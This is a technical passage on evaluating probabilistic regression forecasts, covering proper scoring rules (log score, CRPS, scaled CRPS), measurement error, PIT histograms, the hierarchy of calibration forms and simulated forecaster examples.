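Wide has the better log score, but Narrow has the better CRPS, with an excess one sixth of Wide's. Wide's mistakes are at the noisy inputs, and this difference in noise accounts for a factor of three. The direction of the error accounts for the remaining factor of two.

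The two models fail in different ways, and neither score is incorrect. Narrow's 90 per cent intervals contain only 59 per cent of the quiet outcomes. Wide's 90 per cent intervals contain 99.9 per cent of the noisy outcomes and are twice as wide as they need to be. CRPS is a poor basis for choosing between the models if the forecasts will be used mainly at quiet inputs.

The log score and CRPS can also rank two models the same way. If one model halves the standard deviation at the noisy inputs and another doubles it at the quiet ones, the second model scores better on both. Its mean excess is 0.16 against 0.40 in log score and 0.046 against 0.069 in CRPS. In this case, the extra weight CRPS puts on noisy inputs outweighs its lower penalty for overconfidence.

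### Evening out the weights

The score becomes improper if the only correction for unequal noise is to divide each case's CRPS by its expected value under the stated density. That value is ½ E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the stated density. For a normal outcome, the expected ratio is 1 when the stated density is the true one, but it falls towards 0.41 as the stated standard deviation grows without limit, so a forecaster can always improve the score by stating a wider density.

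Bolin and Wallin restore propriety by adding a logarithmic charge for width. Written as a penalty, their scaled CRPS is

SCRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|.

The proof covers any proper score S with positive penalties. Let h be the expected penalty of a stated density p when p itself is true, and let c be the expected penalty of the true density. The scaled version is S(p, y)/h + log h. Since S is proper, its expected value is at least c/h + log h, which is lowest when h = c. Stating the true density reaches that minimum. When S is the CRPS, this score equals twice the scaled CRPS plus a constant.

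The scaled CRPS is locally scale invariant, and an evaluator can compute it from draws as easily as the ordinary CRPS. But besides changing the weights, it now penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, as the log score does. For a normal outcome, doubling the forecast standard deviation worsens the expected score by 0.137 and halving it worsens the score by 0.235, whatever the noise level. Wide therefore beats Narrow by 0.07 to 0.12.

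The main drawback of the scaled CRPS is that it is undefined when the forecast has no spread. This happens when the forecast is a single value or all the members of an ensemble agree, because E|X − X′| is then 0. The ordinary CRPS is defined in both cases. Bolin and Wallin suggest basing the score on log(E|X − X′| + γ) in such cases, but leave open how to choose the positive constant γ.

Local scale invariance also concerns small errors, so it does not protect against one very bad forecast. In another of Bolin and Wallin's examples, two models, A and B, forecast two outcomes. Both miss one outcome by about 4.5, with A stating a standard deviation of 0.8 and B stating 0.85. Both have the right mean for the other outcome, which is exactly 0, but A states a standard deviation of 0.01 and B states 0.1. Bolin and Wallin consider A clearly better. Its average log score is still slightly worse,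 at 6.42 against 6.38, because the log score of a normal density grows with the square of the miss, and B's density for the missed outcome was a little wider and closer. The scaled CRPS grows only in proportion to the miss and ranks A ahead, at 1.70 against 2.09.

An evaluator can apply the same score to groups of cases, sorting the inputs by something known in advance that tracks the noise, such as the season or the distance to the nearest weather station, and computing a mean score for each group. Waghmare and Ziegel's result that a proper score works in every regression problem also applies within a group defined by the inputs. In the example, Narrow has an excess CRPS of 0.046 at the quiet inputs and none at the noisy ones, while Wide has none at the quiet inputs and 0.27 at the noisy ones. An evaluator never observes the excess, but comparing the two models' mean scores within each group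 would show where each is better.

Scoring the groups separately means that each mean is calculated from fewer cases and the evaluator no longer has a single ranking. Combining the groups with weights fixed in advance restores a single ranking and keeps the score proper. Dividing each group's CRPS by its noise level gives a mean excess of 0.046 for Wide and 0.023 for Narrow, so Narrow still scores better. These weights remove the factor of three due to the noise, but not the factor of two due to the asymmetry.

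Grouping cases by their outcomes is unsafe, because scoring only the cases with extreme outcomes would reward forecasters for exaggerating the chance of extremes. Grouping by each model's stated spread is also unsafe, because a group such as "high spread" would then contain different cases for different models.

An older remedy is the skill score, which compares a model's mean penalty S̄ with the mean penalty of a reference forecast, usually as 1 − S̄/S̄(reference). The reference might be the long-run distribution of outcomes for the time of year. If the reference and the cases are the same for every model, the skill score ranks the models just as the mean score does, so the noisy cases still dominate.

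Dividing each case's CRPS by the reference forecast's CRPS would even out the weights, but the reference's CRPS depends on the outcome, and this changes which density a forecaster should state. Suppose the truth and the reference are both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reference has a small CRPS when the outcome is near 0, so dividing by it gives extra weight to outcomes near the centre. The forecast with the lowest expected ratio is then narrower than the truth, with a standard deviation of about 0.69. Bolin and Wallin warn that skill scores are in general improper, citing work that Allan Murphy published in 1973. Dividing by the reference's stated spread instead would avoid the problem, because the spread is fixed before the outcome occurs.

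### When noisy cases should count for more

Users do not always need equal penalties for equal relative errors. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties, where each count follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the county's population times a common rate. A locally scale-invariant score would remove the weighting by population, so a person in a small county would count for more than a person in a large one. If the forecasts decide how many hospital beds to prepare, an error of 100 patients matters more than an error of one, and the CRPS, which is measured in patients, reflects this. The same holds for an electricity supplier that pays for every unit it forecasts wrongly.

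The choice between the scores thus depends on whether losses grow with absolute or relative errors. Du's *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the log score, partly because scores that use the density away from the outcome lack a direct interpretation. Reporting the CRPS as well takes little extra work, and when the two scores rank forecasts differently, computing them by group can help to find the reason. The choice also matters in training, because the score's weighting influences which inputs a network fits best.

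### Outcomes measured with error

All these calculations treat the recorded outcome as the true one. But thermometers have measurement error, and radar estimates rainfall indirectly. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, study a measured outcome y = x + error, where x is the true value and the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation ω. If x has variance s², then y has variance s² + ω². A proper score computed from y is lowest on average for the distribution of y, so a forecaster who states the correct density for x looks overconfident.

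The bias can be large enough to make a wrong forecast score better than the right one. Suppose the true value follows N(1) and ω is also 1. The table shows the expected log score of each of three forecasts minus that of N(1), so a negative number means the forecast scores better than the true distribution.

| Stated density for the true value | Exact outcomes | Measured outcomes, uncorrected | Measured outcomes, ω² added to the stated variance |
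|---|---|---|---|
| N(0.5) | 0.807 | 2.307 | 0.065 |
| N(1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N(2) | 0.318 | −0.057 | 0.158 |

Without a correction, a forecaster who doubles the true standard deviation has a better expected log score than one who reports it correctly. Kleen shows that rankings by CRPS are less sensitive to gross measurement error than rankings by log score. In this example, N(1) beats N(2) on the CRPS but still loses to N(1.41), because 1.41 is the standard deviation of the measured outcome.

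With heteroscedastic noise, the error also distorts how the spread varies across inputs. If ω is 1 at every input of the running example, the best-scoring standard deviations are 1.41 for quiet inputs and 3.16 for noisy ones. These are 41 and 5 per cent too high, so the contrast between quiet and noisy inputs looks smaller than it is. Instruments with unequal errors can also create a contrast where none exists. If the true standard deviation is 1 at two weather stations but their instruments have errors of 0.5 and 1.5, the best-scoring forecasts have standard deviations of 1.12 and 1.80.

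The simplest remedy is to add the measurement error to the stated density before scoring it. A normal density with variance σ² becomes one with variance σ² + ω², using the value of ω for that case. For an ensemble, the evaluator adds an independent random error to each member. A forecaster who states the true density of x is then scored on the true density of y, and no other forecast can score better on average.

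This makes honest forecasting optimal again, but it shrinks the differences in score between forecasts. In the last column of the table, the penalty for halving the standard deviation falls from 0.807 to 0.065, while the penalty for doubling it falls only from 0.318 to 0.158. The overconfident forecast therefore now scores better than the underconfident one, though still worse than the true distribution.

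Naveau and Bessac describe another correction, by Ferro, that avoids this blurring. It subtracts ω² from the squared error (y − μ)² in the normal log score, which gives the same expected score as exact outcomes would, but individual scores can be extreme. With ω = 1, a forecast of N(0.1) whose centre happens to match the measurement is rewarded with a score of about −51, though the match may be luck. Naveau and Bessac's own version averages the score over the true values that could lie behind the measurement. It has the same mean as Ferro's and never a larger variance. To calculate it, however, the evaluator must know the distribution of the true values, and if that distribution changes with the input, it is what the models are meant to predict.

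Adding a single variance to the stated density also assumes that the error's size does not depend on the true value. For rainfall, Naveau and Bessac multiply the true amount by the error, because adding a normal error could produce negative amounts. The error then grows with the amount of rain, so the evaluator has to combine it with each stated density separately.

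## What uniform PIT values show, and stronger forms of calibration

A mean score can show that one model forecasts better than another, but not whether either model's probabilities match how often events occur. Forecasters usually check this by testing whether the PIT (probability integral transform) values F(y) are uniform. A value of 0.03 means the outcome fell far into the lower tail of the predictive density, and 0.5 means it fell at the median.

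### Why the values are uniform

Take a case whose outcome Y really follows the stated distribution F, and let F be continuous and strictly increasing. For any u between 0 and 1, F(Y) is at or below u exactly when Y is at or below the u-quantile, F⁻¹(u). Therefore

P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u,

which is the cumulative distribution of a uniform variable. The answer is the same whether F is N(1) or N(3), so PIT values put quiet and noisy cases on a common scale and an evaluator can pool them.

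*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) proves the result for forecasts that vary from case to case. If a model is auto-calibrated, its PIT values are uniform among the cases that share a stated density, and they remain uniform when these groups are pooled. Auto-calibration therefore implies PIT calibration, but the converse is false.

### Counts and ensembles

For a discrete outcome, F rises in jumps and F(Y) can take only a few values. If a model states a 70 per cent chance of no goal and a 30 per cent chance of one goal, F(Y) is either 0.7 or 1. The remedy is to pick a random point within the jump:

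Z = F(y−) + V · (F(y) − F(y−))

Here F(y−) is the stated probability of an outcome strictly below y, and V is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1. In the example, zero goals gives a value of Z between 0 and 0.7, and one goal gives a value between 0.7 and 1. If the stated probabilities are right, 70 per cent of the values spread evenly between 0 and 0.7 and the other 30 per cent between 0.7 and 1, so Z is uniform. The histogram varies a little with the random draws of V. *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models* repeats the draw ten times in an example that models goals at the 2018 football World Cup.

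Resin and colleagues study double PIT calibration, an alternative that Yang proposed for count data in 2024. It compares the distribution of F(Y), without added randomness, with the distribution F(Y) would have if the forecasts were correct. For continuous densities this is the same as PIT calibration, but for discrete outcomes a forecast can satisfy either one and fail the other.

For an ensemble, the counterpart of the PIT value is the rank of the outcome among the members. A good ensemble makes every rank equally likely, as in the earlier example with nine draws. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning weather model, gives the condition for this as exchangeability, meaning that reordering the outcome and the members does not change their joint distribution. Rainfall forecasts can produce ties, because the outcome and many members may all be exactly zero. *IRENE* (2026), which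 forecasts rain over Italy from radar images, picks one of the tied ranks at random.

Ranks from ensembles of different sizes are hard to compare, so *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017) converts rank i among m members into a random number between (i − 1)/(m + 1) and i/(m + 1), which can go into the same histogram as ordinary PIT values. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) notes that even when the histogram is flat, small ensembles tend to look overconfident if the share of members above a threshold is used as a probability.

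### Reading the histogram

If the stated densities are too narrow, too many outcomes land in their tails, so the PIT values pile up near 0 and 1 and the histogram is U-shaped. If the densities are too wide, the values gather around 0.5 and the histogram is hump-shaped. If the stated means are too low, outcomes tend to fall in the upper part of the densities and the histogram slopes upwards.

Gneiting and Ranjan simulated 10,000 outcomes with a true standard deviation of 1 around a known mean. Stated standard deviations of 0.75, 1 and 1.25 produced U-shaped, flat and hump-shaped PIT histograms, respectively. They summarise the shape by the variance of the PIT values, which is 1/12, or 0.083, for a uniform variable. For normal densities with the right mean, this variance equals arcsin(r/(1 + r))/(2π), where r is the true variance divided by the stated one. The formula gives 0.111 for a stated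 standard deviation of 0.75 and 0.064 for 1.25.

These readings assume that the same fault affects every case. When noise levels differ, the pooled histogram combines different shapes. Forecaster D, who states N(2.24) for every input, is an example. The table gives the percentage of D's PIT values in each tenth of the scale. The upper half mirrors the lower half, and the target for each tenth is 10 per cent.

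| PIT value | Quiet inputs | Noisy inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.2 | 17.0 | 8.6 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 16.5 | 7.7 | 12.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 21.4 | 7.5 | 14.5 |

The PIT histogram is a steep hump for the quiet inputs, a U for the noisy inputs, and a hump with slightly raised edges for the pool. The pooled PIT variance is 0.069, so D is overdispersed by Gneiting and Ranjan's definition. Narrowing every density in response would make the forecasts for noisy inputs worse. The pooled histogram would also look the same if the noise never changed and every outcome followed the heavy-tailed mixture that B states. Ten bins are also too coarse to show how poorly D fits the tails. The lowest bin has too few outcomes, but 2.1 per cent of all outcomes fall below D's 1 per cent quantile, about twice as many as there should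 be.

C's densities are too wide for quiet inputs, which produces a hump, and too narrow for noisy ones, which produces a U. Together the two shapes make a flat histogram. Errors in the mean can also look like errors in the spread. If a model gives the correct standard deviation of 1 everywhere, but its mean is 1 too high for half the inputs and 1 too low for the other half, the two sloping histograms combine into a U. Each outer tenth then holds 20 per cent of the values, and each of the two central tenths holds only 6 per cent.

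Podsztavek, Jordan and colleagues, in *Automatic Miscalibration Diagnosis* (2024), warn that when a histogram's shape has several causes, inexperienced users can find it difficult or even impossible to interpret. They trained a network to estimate from a histogram the distribution of outcomes that would have produced it if every stated density were a standard normal. For a model that predicts the release years of songs, the network estimated a right-skewed distribution. Replacing the model's normal density with a mixture of five normals lowered the mean log score from 3.37 to 3.09 and the CRPS from 4.32 to 4.04. But the method assumes one distribution of outcomes for all cases, so it would probably attribute D's histogram to heavy tails, not to changing noise.

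Separate PIT histograms help if the evaluator knows a variable that changes with the noise level. *IRENE* computes one histogram for each lead time as well as one for the whole forecast, so errors at short and long lead times cannot cancel unnoticed.

### Coverage as a folded PIT value

Many evaluations report interval coverage instead of PIT values. The central interval at level c runs from the (1 − c)/2 quantile of the stated density to the (1 + c)/2 quantile. With a continuous, strictly increasing F, the outcome lies inside it exactly when

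(1 − c)/2 ≤ F(y) ≤ (1 + c)/2, or equivalently |2F(y) − 1| ≤ c.

Coverage at level c is the share of cases whose folded value |2F(y) − 1| is at most c. A plot of coverage against c from 0 to 1 is therefore the cumulative distribution of the folded values. Coverage equals c at every level if and only if the folded values are uniform.

Folding the PIT values discards which side of the median each outcome fell on. Suppose the PIT values have density 2(1 − u). The densities at u and 1 − u always add up to 2, so the folded values are uniform and every central interval has exactly its nominal coverage. Yet 75 per cent of outcomes fall below the stated median. For the 90 per cent intervals, 9.75 per cent of outcomes fall below the lower limit and 0.25 per cent fall above the upper limit, which would matter to someone who relies on the lower limit.

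Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, prove that the coverage error, averaged over all levels, is at most twice the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the PIT values and the uniform one. Nearly uniform PIT values therefore guarantee nearly correct coverage on average over the levels. To recover the full PIT distribution from coverage, an evaluator needs one-sided intervals, which run from minus infinity up to each quantile.

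### The ladder of calibration

Gneiting and Resin arrange the main forms of calibration by strength. The stronger forms require calibration within each group of cases whose predictive densities share some feature.

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | Among cases with the same stated F, outcomes follow F |
| Quantile calibration | For every level α, among cases with the same stated α-quantile, a share α of outcomes is at or below it |
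| Threshold calibration | For every threshold t, among cases with the same F(t), a share F(t) of outcomes is at or below t |
| PIT calibration | Over all cases, PIT values are uniform |
| Marginal calibration | For every threshold t, the average of F(t) over all cases equals the share of outcomes at or below t |

For continuous densities, auto-calibration implies all the other forms. Threshold calibration implies marginal calibration, by averaging over the groups. Quantile calibration implies PIT calibration in the same way, because an outcome is at or below the stated α-quantile exactly when its PIT value is at most α. This last implication can fail for discrete outcomes, and Gneiting and Resin give a three-valued forecast that is quantile and threshold calibrated but not PIT calibrated.

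If every F is strictly increasing, F(t) equals α exactly when the α-quantile equals t. Gneiting and Resin use this to prove that quantile and threshold calibration are equivalent when the model has a countable set of possible densities, all continuous and strictly increasing on the same range. They conjecture that the set need not be countable. *Isotonic conditional laws* (2023) introduces isotonic calibration, which is weaker than auto-calibration but implies both quantile and threshold calibration.

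Neither of the two weakest forms, PIT calibration and marginal calibration, implies the other. C is PIT calibrated but not marginally calibrated, because it gives outcomes beyond ±3 an average probability of 12.5 per cent, while 16 per cent of outcomes fall there. The staircase distribution of a small ensemble drawn from the true distribution is marginally calibrated, because its errors average out over many ensembles, but Resin and colleagues show that it is not PIT calibrated.

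Requiring both forms together is still not enough. Gneiting and Ranjan had conjectured this, and Gneiting and Resin prove it with an example. Outcomes lie between 0 and 3, and within each unit interval both the stated and the true density are flat. Three situations are equally likely:

| Stated probabilities of the three intervals | True probabilities | Share with F(y) ≤ ¼ | Share with F(y) ≤ ½ | Share with F(y) ≤ ¾ |
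|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The forecast and true probabilities both average one third for each interval, so the forecast is marginally calibrated. The last three columns average ¼, ½ and ¾, and the cumulative distribution of the PIT values is a straight line between those points, so the forecast is also PIT calibrated. But in the second situation the model assigns a probability of 50 per cent to the middle interval, where 80 per cent of outcomes fall, so the forecast is not auto-calibrated. It also fails threshold calibration, because when the forecast probability of an outcome of at most 1.5 is 62.5 per cent, such outcomes occur only 55 per cent of the time.

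Gneiting and Ranjan prove that PIT calibration and auto-calibration are equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes, so no such example exists in that case. Experience with probabilities of rain is therefore a poor guide to densities, where this equivalence does not hold.

Even quantile and threshold calibration together don't imply auto-calibration. Gneiting and Resin construct two forecasts whose cumulative distribution functions coincide over part of the range. At a threshold in that part, both forecasts give the same probability, so a calibration check groups them together and their errors can cancel.

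Changing noise makes this kind of mixing common. A model can give an outcome of at most 10 a probability of 84 per cent with a density that has mean 9 and standard deviation 1, or with one that has mean 7 and standard deviation 3. Suppose the means of C's densities are unrelated to the noise and vary over a range far wider than it. Then about half of the cases with a stated 95 per cent quantile close to 10 are quiet and half are noisy. The errors in the two groups cancel, as they do in the pooled histogram, so C is very nearly quantile calibrated. If every mean were 0, the same check would reveal C's miscalibration, because the stated 95 per cent quantile would separate quiet inputs, where it is 2.1, from noisy ones, where it is 4.2.

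### Honest statements that ignore the input

Every form of calibration on the ladder depends only on the stated densities and the outcomes, so a model can satisfy even the strongest form without using the input, as the uninformed forecaster does. B is auto-calibrated for the same reason, but its 90 per cent intervals contain nearly all the low-noise outcomes and only 80 per cent of the high-noise ones.

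The same is true of predictions of a mean. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) points out that a model that predicts the overall average for everyone is auto-calibrated on the data used to compute that average, but not necessarily on new data. It uses the term strong calibration to mean that the prediction is right at every input. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) calls the corresponding property of predictive densities individual calibration.

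A model can be PIT calibrated and still misuse the input. In an example by Pion and Vazquez, the outcome is always a constant c and the input x is uniform between 0 and 1. The model predicts a normal density with standard deviation 1 and mean c + Φ⁻¹(x), which ranges over the whole real line. Its PIT value is 1 − x, so the histogram is flat.

The difference matters to anyone who acts on a single forecast. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a 95 per cent range for the fall in blood pressure after treatment. The ranges could be right for 95 per cent of all patients and still wrong for every patient under 25.

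### Refuting and certifying calibration given the input

A model that is calibrated given the input has uniform PIT values at every input, and so in every group defined by the inputs. A clear failure in one group is enough to show that a model is not calibrated in this sense. For example, B's 90 per cent intervals almost always contain all of 100 quiet outcomes, but the chance of this would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, if B were right at every input.

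Passing such a check is much weaker evidence, because the noise may vary with something that the groups don't separate. Zhao and colleagues prove that no test on a finite data set can close this gap. They assume that no exact input value ever repeats and that the model always states the same continuous density for the same input. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that some test passes the model with probability κ on data from the true distribution. For every possible input, draw one outcome from its true distribution and fix it permanently. This gives an alternative world without noise, where the input determines the outcome through some wildly irregular function.
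2. Since no input repeats, a data set from a randomly chosen world of this kind has exactly the same distribution as a data set from the original one. Averaged over these worlds, the test therefore passes the model with probability κ, so in at least one of them it does so with probability κ or more.
3. In that world the model is badly wrong everywhere. At any given input the PIT value is always the same number instead of being uniform. The average distance between the two cumulative distributions is at least ¼ at every input.

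Thus no test can distinguish noise from an irregular function when the data contain only one outcome per input. The same conclusion holds if the alternative world has a small enough amount of noise. Zhao and colleagues extend the proof to show that, for any given share below one half, no test can certify that PIT values are close to uniform in every group containing at least that share of the inputs. In the alternative world, splitting the inputs by whether their outcomes lie above or below the stated median gives two groups, at least one of which contains at least half of all inputs.

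Barber and colleagues prove a similar limit for methods that construct intervals. They cite earlier results by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that any method with guaranteed 95 per cent coverage at every input, whatever the distribution, must produce intervals of infinite average length when inputs don't repeat. They then consider a weaker guarantee of 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least 10 per cent of cases. A crude way to achieve this is to use intervals that miss only 0.5 per cent of all outcomes, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they are at most 5 per cent of it. They prove that no method with this guarantee can produce intervals with a shorter average length than this approach and simple variants of it allow. For normal noise with a constant spread, the intervals must be about 5.6 standard deviations wide, instead of the 3.9 that suffice for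 95 per cent coverage.

Guarantees become useful again when the evaluator limits the groups in advance, for example to age bands or to sets of patients with similar measurements. Their usefulness depends on how flexible the collection of groups is relative to the number of cases. Barber and colleagues measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. For balls in a space of d inputs, it is d + 1, which is small for most data sets. Their method gives each input the widest interval required by any group containing it, so an input with little noise may get a needlessly wide interval if it shares a group with noisier ones.

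One can also assume that the true density changes smoothly with the input, so that outcomes at neighbouring inputs are almost repeated draws from the same density. But Zhao and colleagues note that such assumptions are usually hard to verify and become less useful as the number of input variables grows. They instead propose randomised forecasts, which can be calibrated at every input because the forecast varies randomly. A useless forecast can easily have this property too. For example, a model can draw r at random and output an extremely wide normal density, placed so that F(y) is close to r for any plausible outcome y. Their training method therefore also rewards sharpness.

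### Comparing outcomes with a stated variance

One way to check a model of changing noise is to sort cases by stated spread, but this check can reject correct forecasts if it simply compares the stated variance with the variance of the outcomes in each group. In Gneiting and Resin's example, the informed forecaster from earlier always states a variance of 1, so all cases form one group. The outcomes in that group have a variance of 2, although every stated density is correct.

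The extra 1 comes from the means. If a model is auto-calibrated, the outcomes in a group with stated variance v have variance v plus the variance of the stated means within the group. If the means vary with variance 4 at both quiet and noisy inputs, correct stated variances of 1 and 9 would be compared with outcome variances of 5 and 13. The model would seem to understate the noise everywhere and to exaggerate the ratio between the noisy and quiet variances. Checks on standard deviations and interquartile ranges have the same problem, but an auto-calibrated model always passes a check on means, quantiles or threshold probabilities.

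Subtracting each case's stated mean m before pooling solves the problem. If the outcomes that share a stated density follow that density, their average (y − m)² equals its variance v, and so does the average over all cases with stated variance v. A mismatch can still come from an error in the stated mean, since an error of b adds b² to the average.

PIT values account for the stated mean, so differences in the means don't distort a separate PIT histogram for each level of stated spread. These histograms also test the shape of the density. Sorting by stated spread is sound for checking a single model, though it can mislead when comparing models. It reveals C's miscalibration even when the means vary widely, because the histograms are hump-shaped for small stated spreads and U-shaped for large ones. B has only one stated spread, and its single histogram is flat.

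## Simulated forecasters whose true noise is known

In a simulation, the evaluator chooses the true densities, which are unknown for real data, and draws the outcomes from them. The evaluator can then check whether a diagnostic gives the right answer. Gneiting and colleagues built such a simulation in 2007, and later papers have used it repeatedly.

### Four nearly flat histograms

The simulation has 10,000 independent cases. In each case, the computer draws a mean μ from a standard normal distribution and then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The noise is homoscedastic, so the forecasters differ mainly in how they use μ.

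The ideal forecaster is the informed forecaster described earlier, who states the true density. The climatological forecaster is the uninformed one, who always states the long-run distribution of outcomes.

The other two forecasters know μ but state the wrong density. The unfocused forecaster states an equal mixture of the true density and a copy shifted up or down by 1, choosing the direction by coin toss. Hamill's forecaster is named after the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, who published an example of this type in 2001. It assigns each case at random to one of three students. The first states a mean that is ½ too high and the second one that is ½ too low, both with the correct variance of 1. The third states the correct mean but a variance of 1.69.

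| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% / 90% intervals | Average width of 50% / 90% intervals | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% / 90.0% | 1.35 / 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 51.3% / 90.7% | 1.91 / 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% / 90.1% | 1.52 / 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% / 89.5% | 1.49 / 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

All four PIT histograms look flat, even with 20 bins. Coverage does not distinguish the forecasters either. With 10,000 cases, the standard error of coverage is about 0.5 percentage points at the 50 per cent level and 0.3 at the 90 per cent level. The unfocused forecaster's 50 per cent intervals came closer to their target than the ideal forecaster's. Both proper scores rank the forecasters in the same order: ideal, Hamill's, unfocused, climatological.

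The unfocused forecaster's PIT values are exactly uniform. With distances measured from μ, the stated cumulative distribution at x is ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)] when the copy is shifted up. When the copy is shifted down, the stated density has the same shape but sits 1 lower. So if x is the stated p-quantile in the first case, x − 1 is the stated p-quantile in the second. Outcomes fall below these two points with probabilities Φ(x) and Φ(x − 1). The two cases are equally likely, so the PIT value falls below p with probability ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)], which equals p by the definition of x.

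For Hamill's forecaster, the cancellation is only approximate. The two biased students produce sloping histograms that combine into a U, and the third student produces a hump. The cumulative distribution of the combined PIT values differs from uniform by at most 0.0032. This gap is too small to detect with 10,000 values, because the observed cumulative distribution has a standard error of 0.005 at the middle of the scale.

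Neither forecaster is auto-calibrated. Suppose the unfocused forecaster issues an equal mixture of normals centred at 1 and 2. Either μ was 1 and the copy was shifted up, or μ was 2 and the copy was shifted down. Since μ is standard normal, the first case is about four and a half times as likely as the second. When this forecast is issued, the outcomes therefore follow a mixture with weights of about 82 per cent on the normal centred at 1 and 18 per cent on the one centred at 2, rather than equal weights. Gneiting and Ranjan therefore class the unfocused forecast as not ideal, unlike the climatological one.

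Sorting the cases by stated variance makes the fault in Hamill's forecaster easier to see. When the stated variance is 1, the bias of ½ raises the average squared error around the stated mean to 1.25. When the stated variance is 1.69, the average squared error is 1. The forecaster thus states the smaller variance where the errors are larger. Its 90 per cent intervals contain about 86 per cent of the outcomes when the stated variance is 1 and 97 per cent when it is 1.69.

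A check of marginal calibration would also detect the problem with the unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster. Averaged over all cases, the unfocused forecaster's stated distribution has a variance of 2.5 and Hamill's has 2.40, while the outcomes have a variance of 2. Gneiting and colleagues plotted the average stated distribution against the observed one and found that both forecasters were too spread out, while the ideal and climatological forecasters passed the check.

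### The objection from time series

Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, object that the example has features that are unrealistic in time-series forecasting. They consider it a weak basis for calling the existing calibration checks inadequate. In an earlier working paper with the same title, they also concluded that forecasters don't need a separate criterion of sharpness. The abstract of the published article omits this conclusion.

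Much of the objection concerns independence. In the 2007 simulation, each μ is unrelated to the one before, so past outcomes don't help predict the next one, as they do for inflation and economic growth. A forecaster who ignores part of the history of such a series tends to make similar errors several times in a row, and the PIT values are then dependent even if their histogram is flat. Diebold (2021), in *Unconditional and Conditional Density Forecast Calibration*, recalls that Diebold, Gunther and Tay had already insisted in 1998 on checking both uniformity and independence. On this reading, Gneiting and colleagues showed the weakness of checking uniformity alone.

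In the alternative experiment in *Combining Forecasts* (Wallis, 2011), each outcome is a weighted sum of the previous two outcomes plus normal noise with variance 1. One forecaster uses only the latest outcome. The other receives data one period late and uses only the outcome before that. Both state the correct distribution given what they use, so both have flat PIT histograms. Wallis then applied a test by Berkowitz, which converts the PIT values to a normal scale and checks for a wrong mean, a wrong variance or correlation between neighbouring values. The table gives the share of 500 samples, each with 150 outcomes, in which the test rejected the forecaster at the 5 per cent level.

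| Type of series | Stated variance, latest outcome / delayed data | Rejections, latest outcome / delayed data |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 1.56 / 4.52 | 100% / 100% |
| Close to white noise | 1.04 / 1.02 | 17% / 30% |
| Oscillating | 1.10 / 1.27 | 62% / 97% |

Rejection rates are low in the second row because the ideal variance is 1 and both forecasters are almost ideal, so the test has little miscalibration to detect. In a fourth series, the outcome depends only on the value two periods back, so the latest outcome doesn't help the forecaster who uses it. That forecaster states the long-run distribution, with a variance of 10.26, and is effectively a climatological forecaster. The test rejected it in 99 per cent of samples.

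So the objection holds when the neglected information lies in the history of the series, which is the case Mitchell and Wallis have in mind. It fails for the 2007 simulation, because the cases there are independent. The PIT values of all four forecasters are therefore independent too, and a joint check of uniformity and independence can detect no more than a histogram can. Most regression data sets are of this kind. Patients and molecules come in no particular order, and shuffling them would destroy any pattern that an arbitrary order had produced.

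Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, makes the more general point that calibration is relative to the information on which a forecast is conditioned, and the past of the series is only one example of such information. If forecasters can also use a second series, independent and uniform PIT values do not show that they have used it properly. A check for independence and uniformity can also reject an ideal forecast made several steps ahead, because the forecast cannot use the outcomes in between and its PIT values are therefore generally dependent.

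Tsyplakov adds an artificial series in which every outcome is exactly standard normal but depends on the one before through a function so complicated that the usual tests detect no dependence. A forecaster who always states the standard normal density therefore passes these tests, although somebody who knew the function could state a far narrower density. If the remaining noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected log score would fall from 1.42 to −0.88. Comparing scores would reveal this gap, but only if somebody supplied the better forecast.

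Berkowitz's test, which was designed for time series, can also fail to detect changing noise. Suppose that the quiet and noisy inputs of the running example arrive in long runs, and that B states its one mixture throughout. The PIT values then cluster near ½ during quiet runs and scatter towards 0 and 1 during noisy ones. Neighbouring values are still uncorrelated, because an outcome is as likely to be positive as negative whatever came before. Their distances from ½ are related, but Berkowitz's test does not check for this. An evaluator can check by correlating (PIT − ½)² with its own past values. Gneiting and colleagues plotted such correlations for wind speed forecasts, and positive correlations at lags of up to five hours suggested to them that one of the models had not captured changes in the noise.

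Gneiting and colleagues called their forecasters caricatures, but added that climatological reference forecasts and conditional biases are common in practice. That seems a sufficient defence, because a counterexample only has to show that a check can fail. The running example does the same for a fault that heteroscedastic regressors can easily have.

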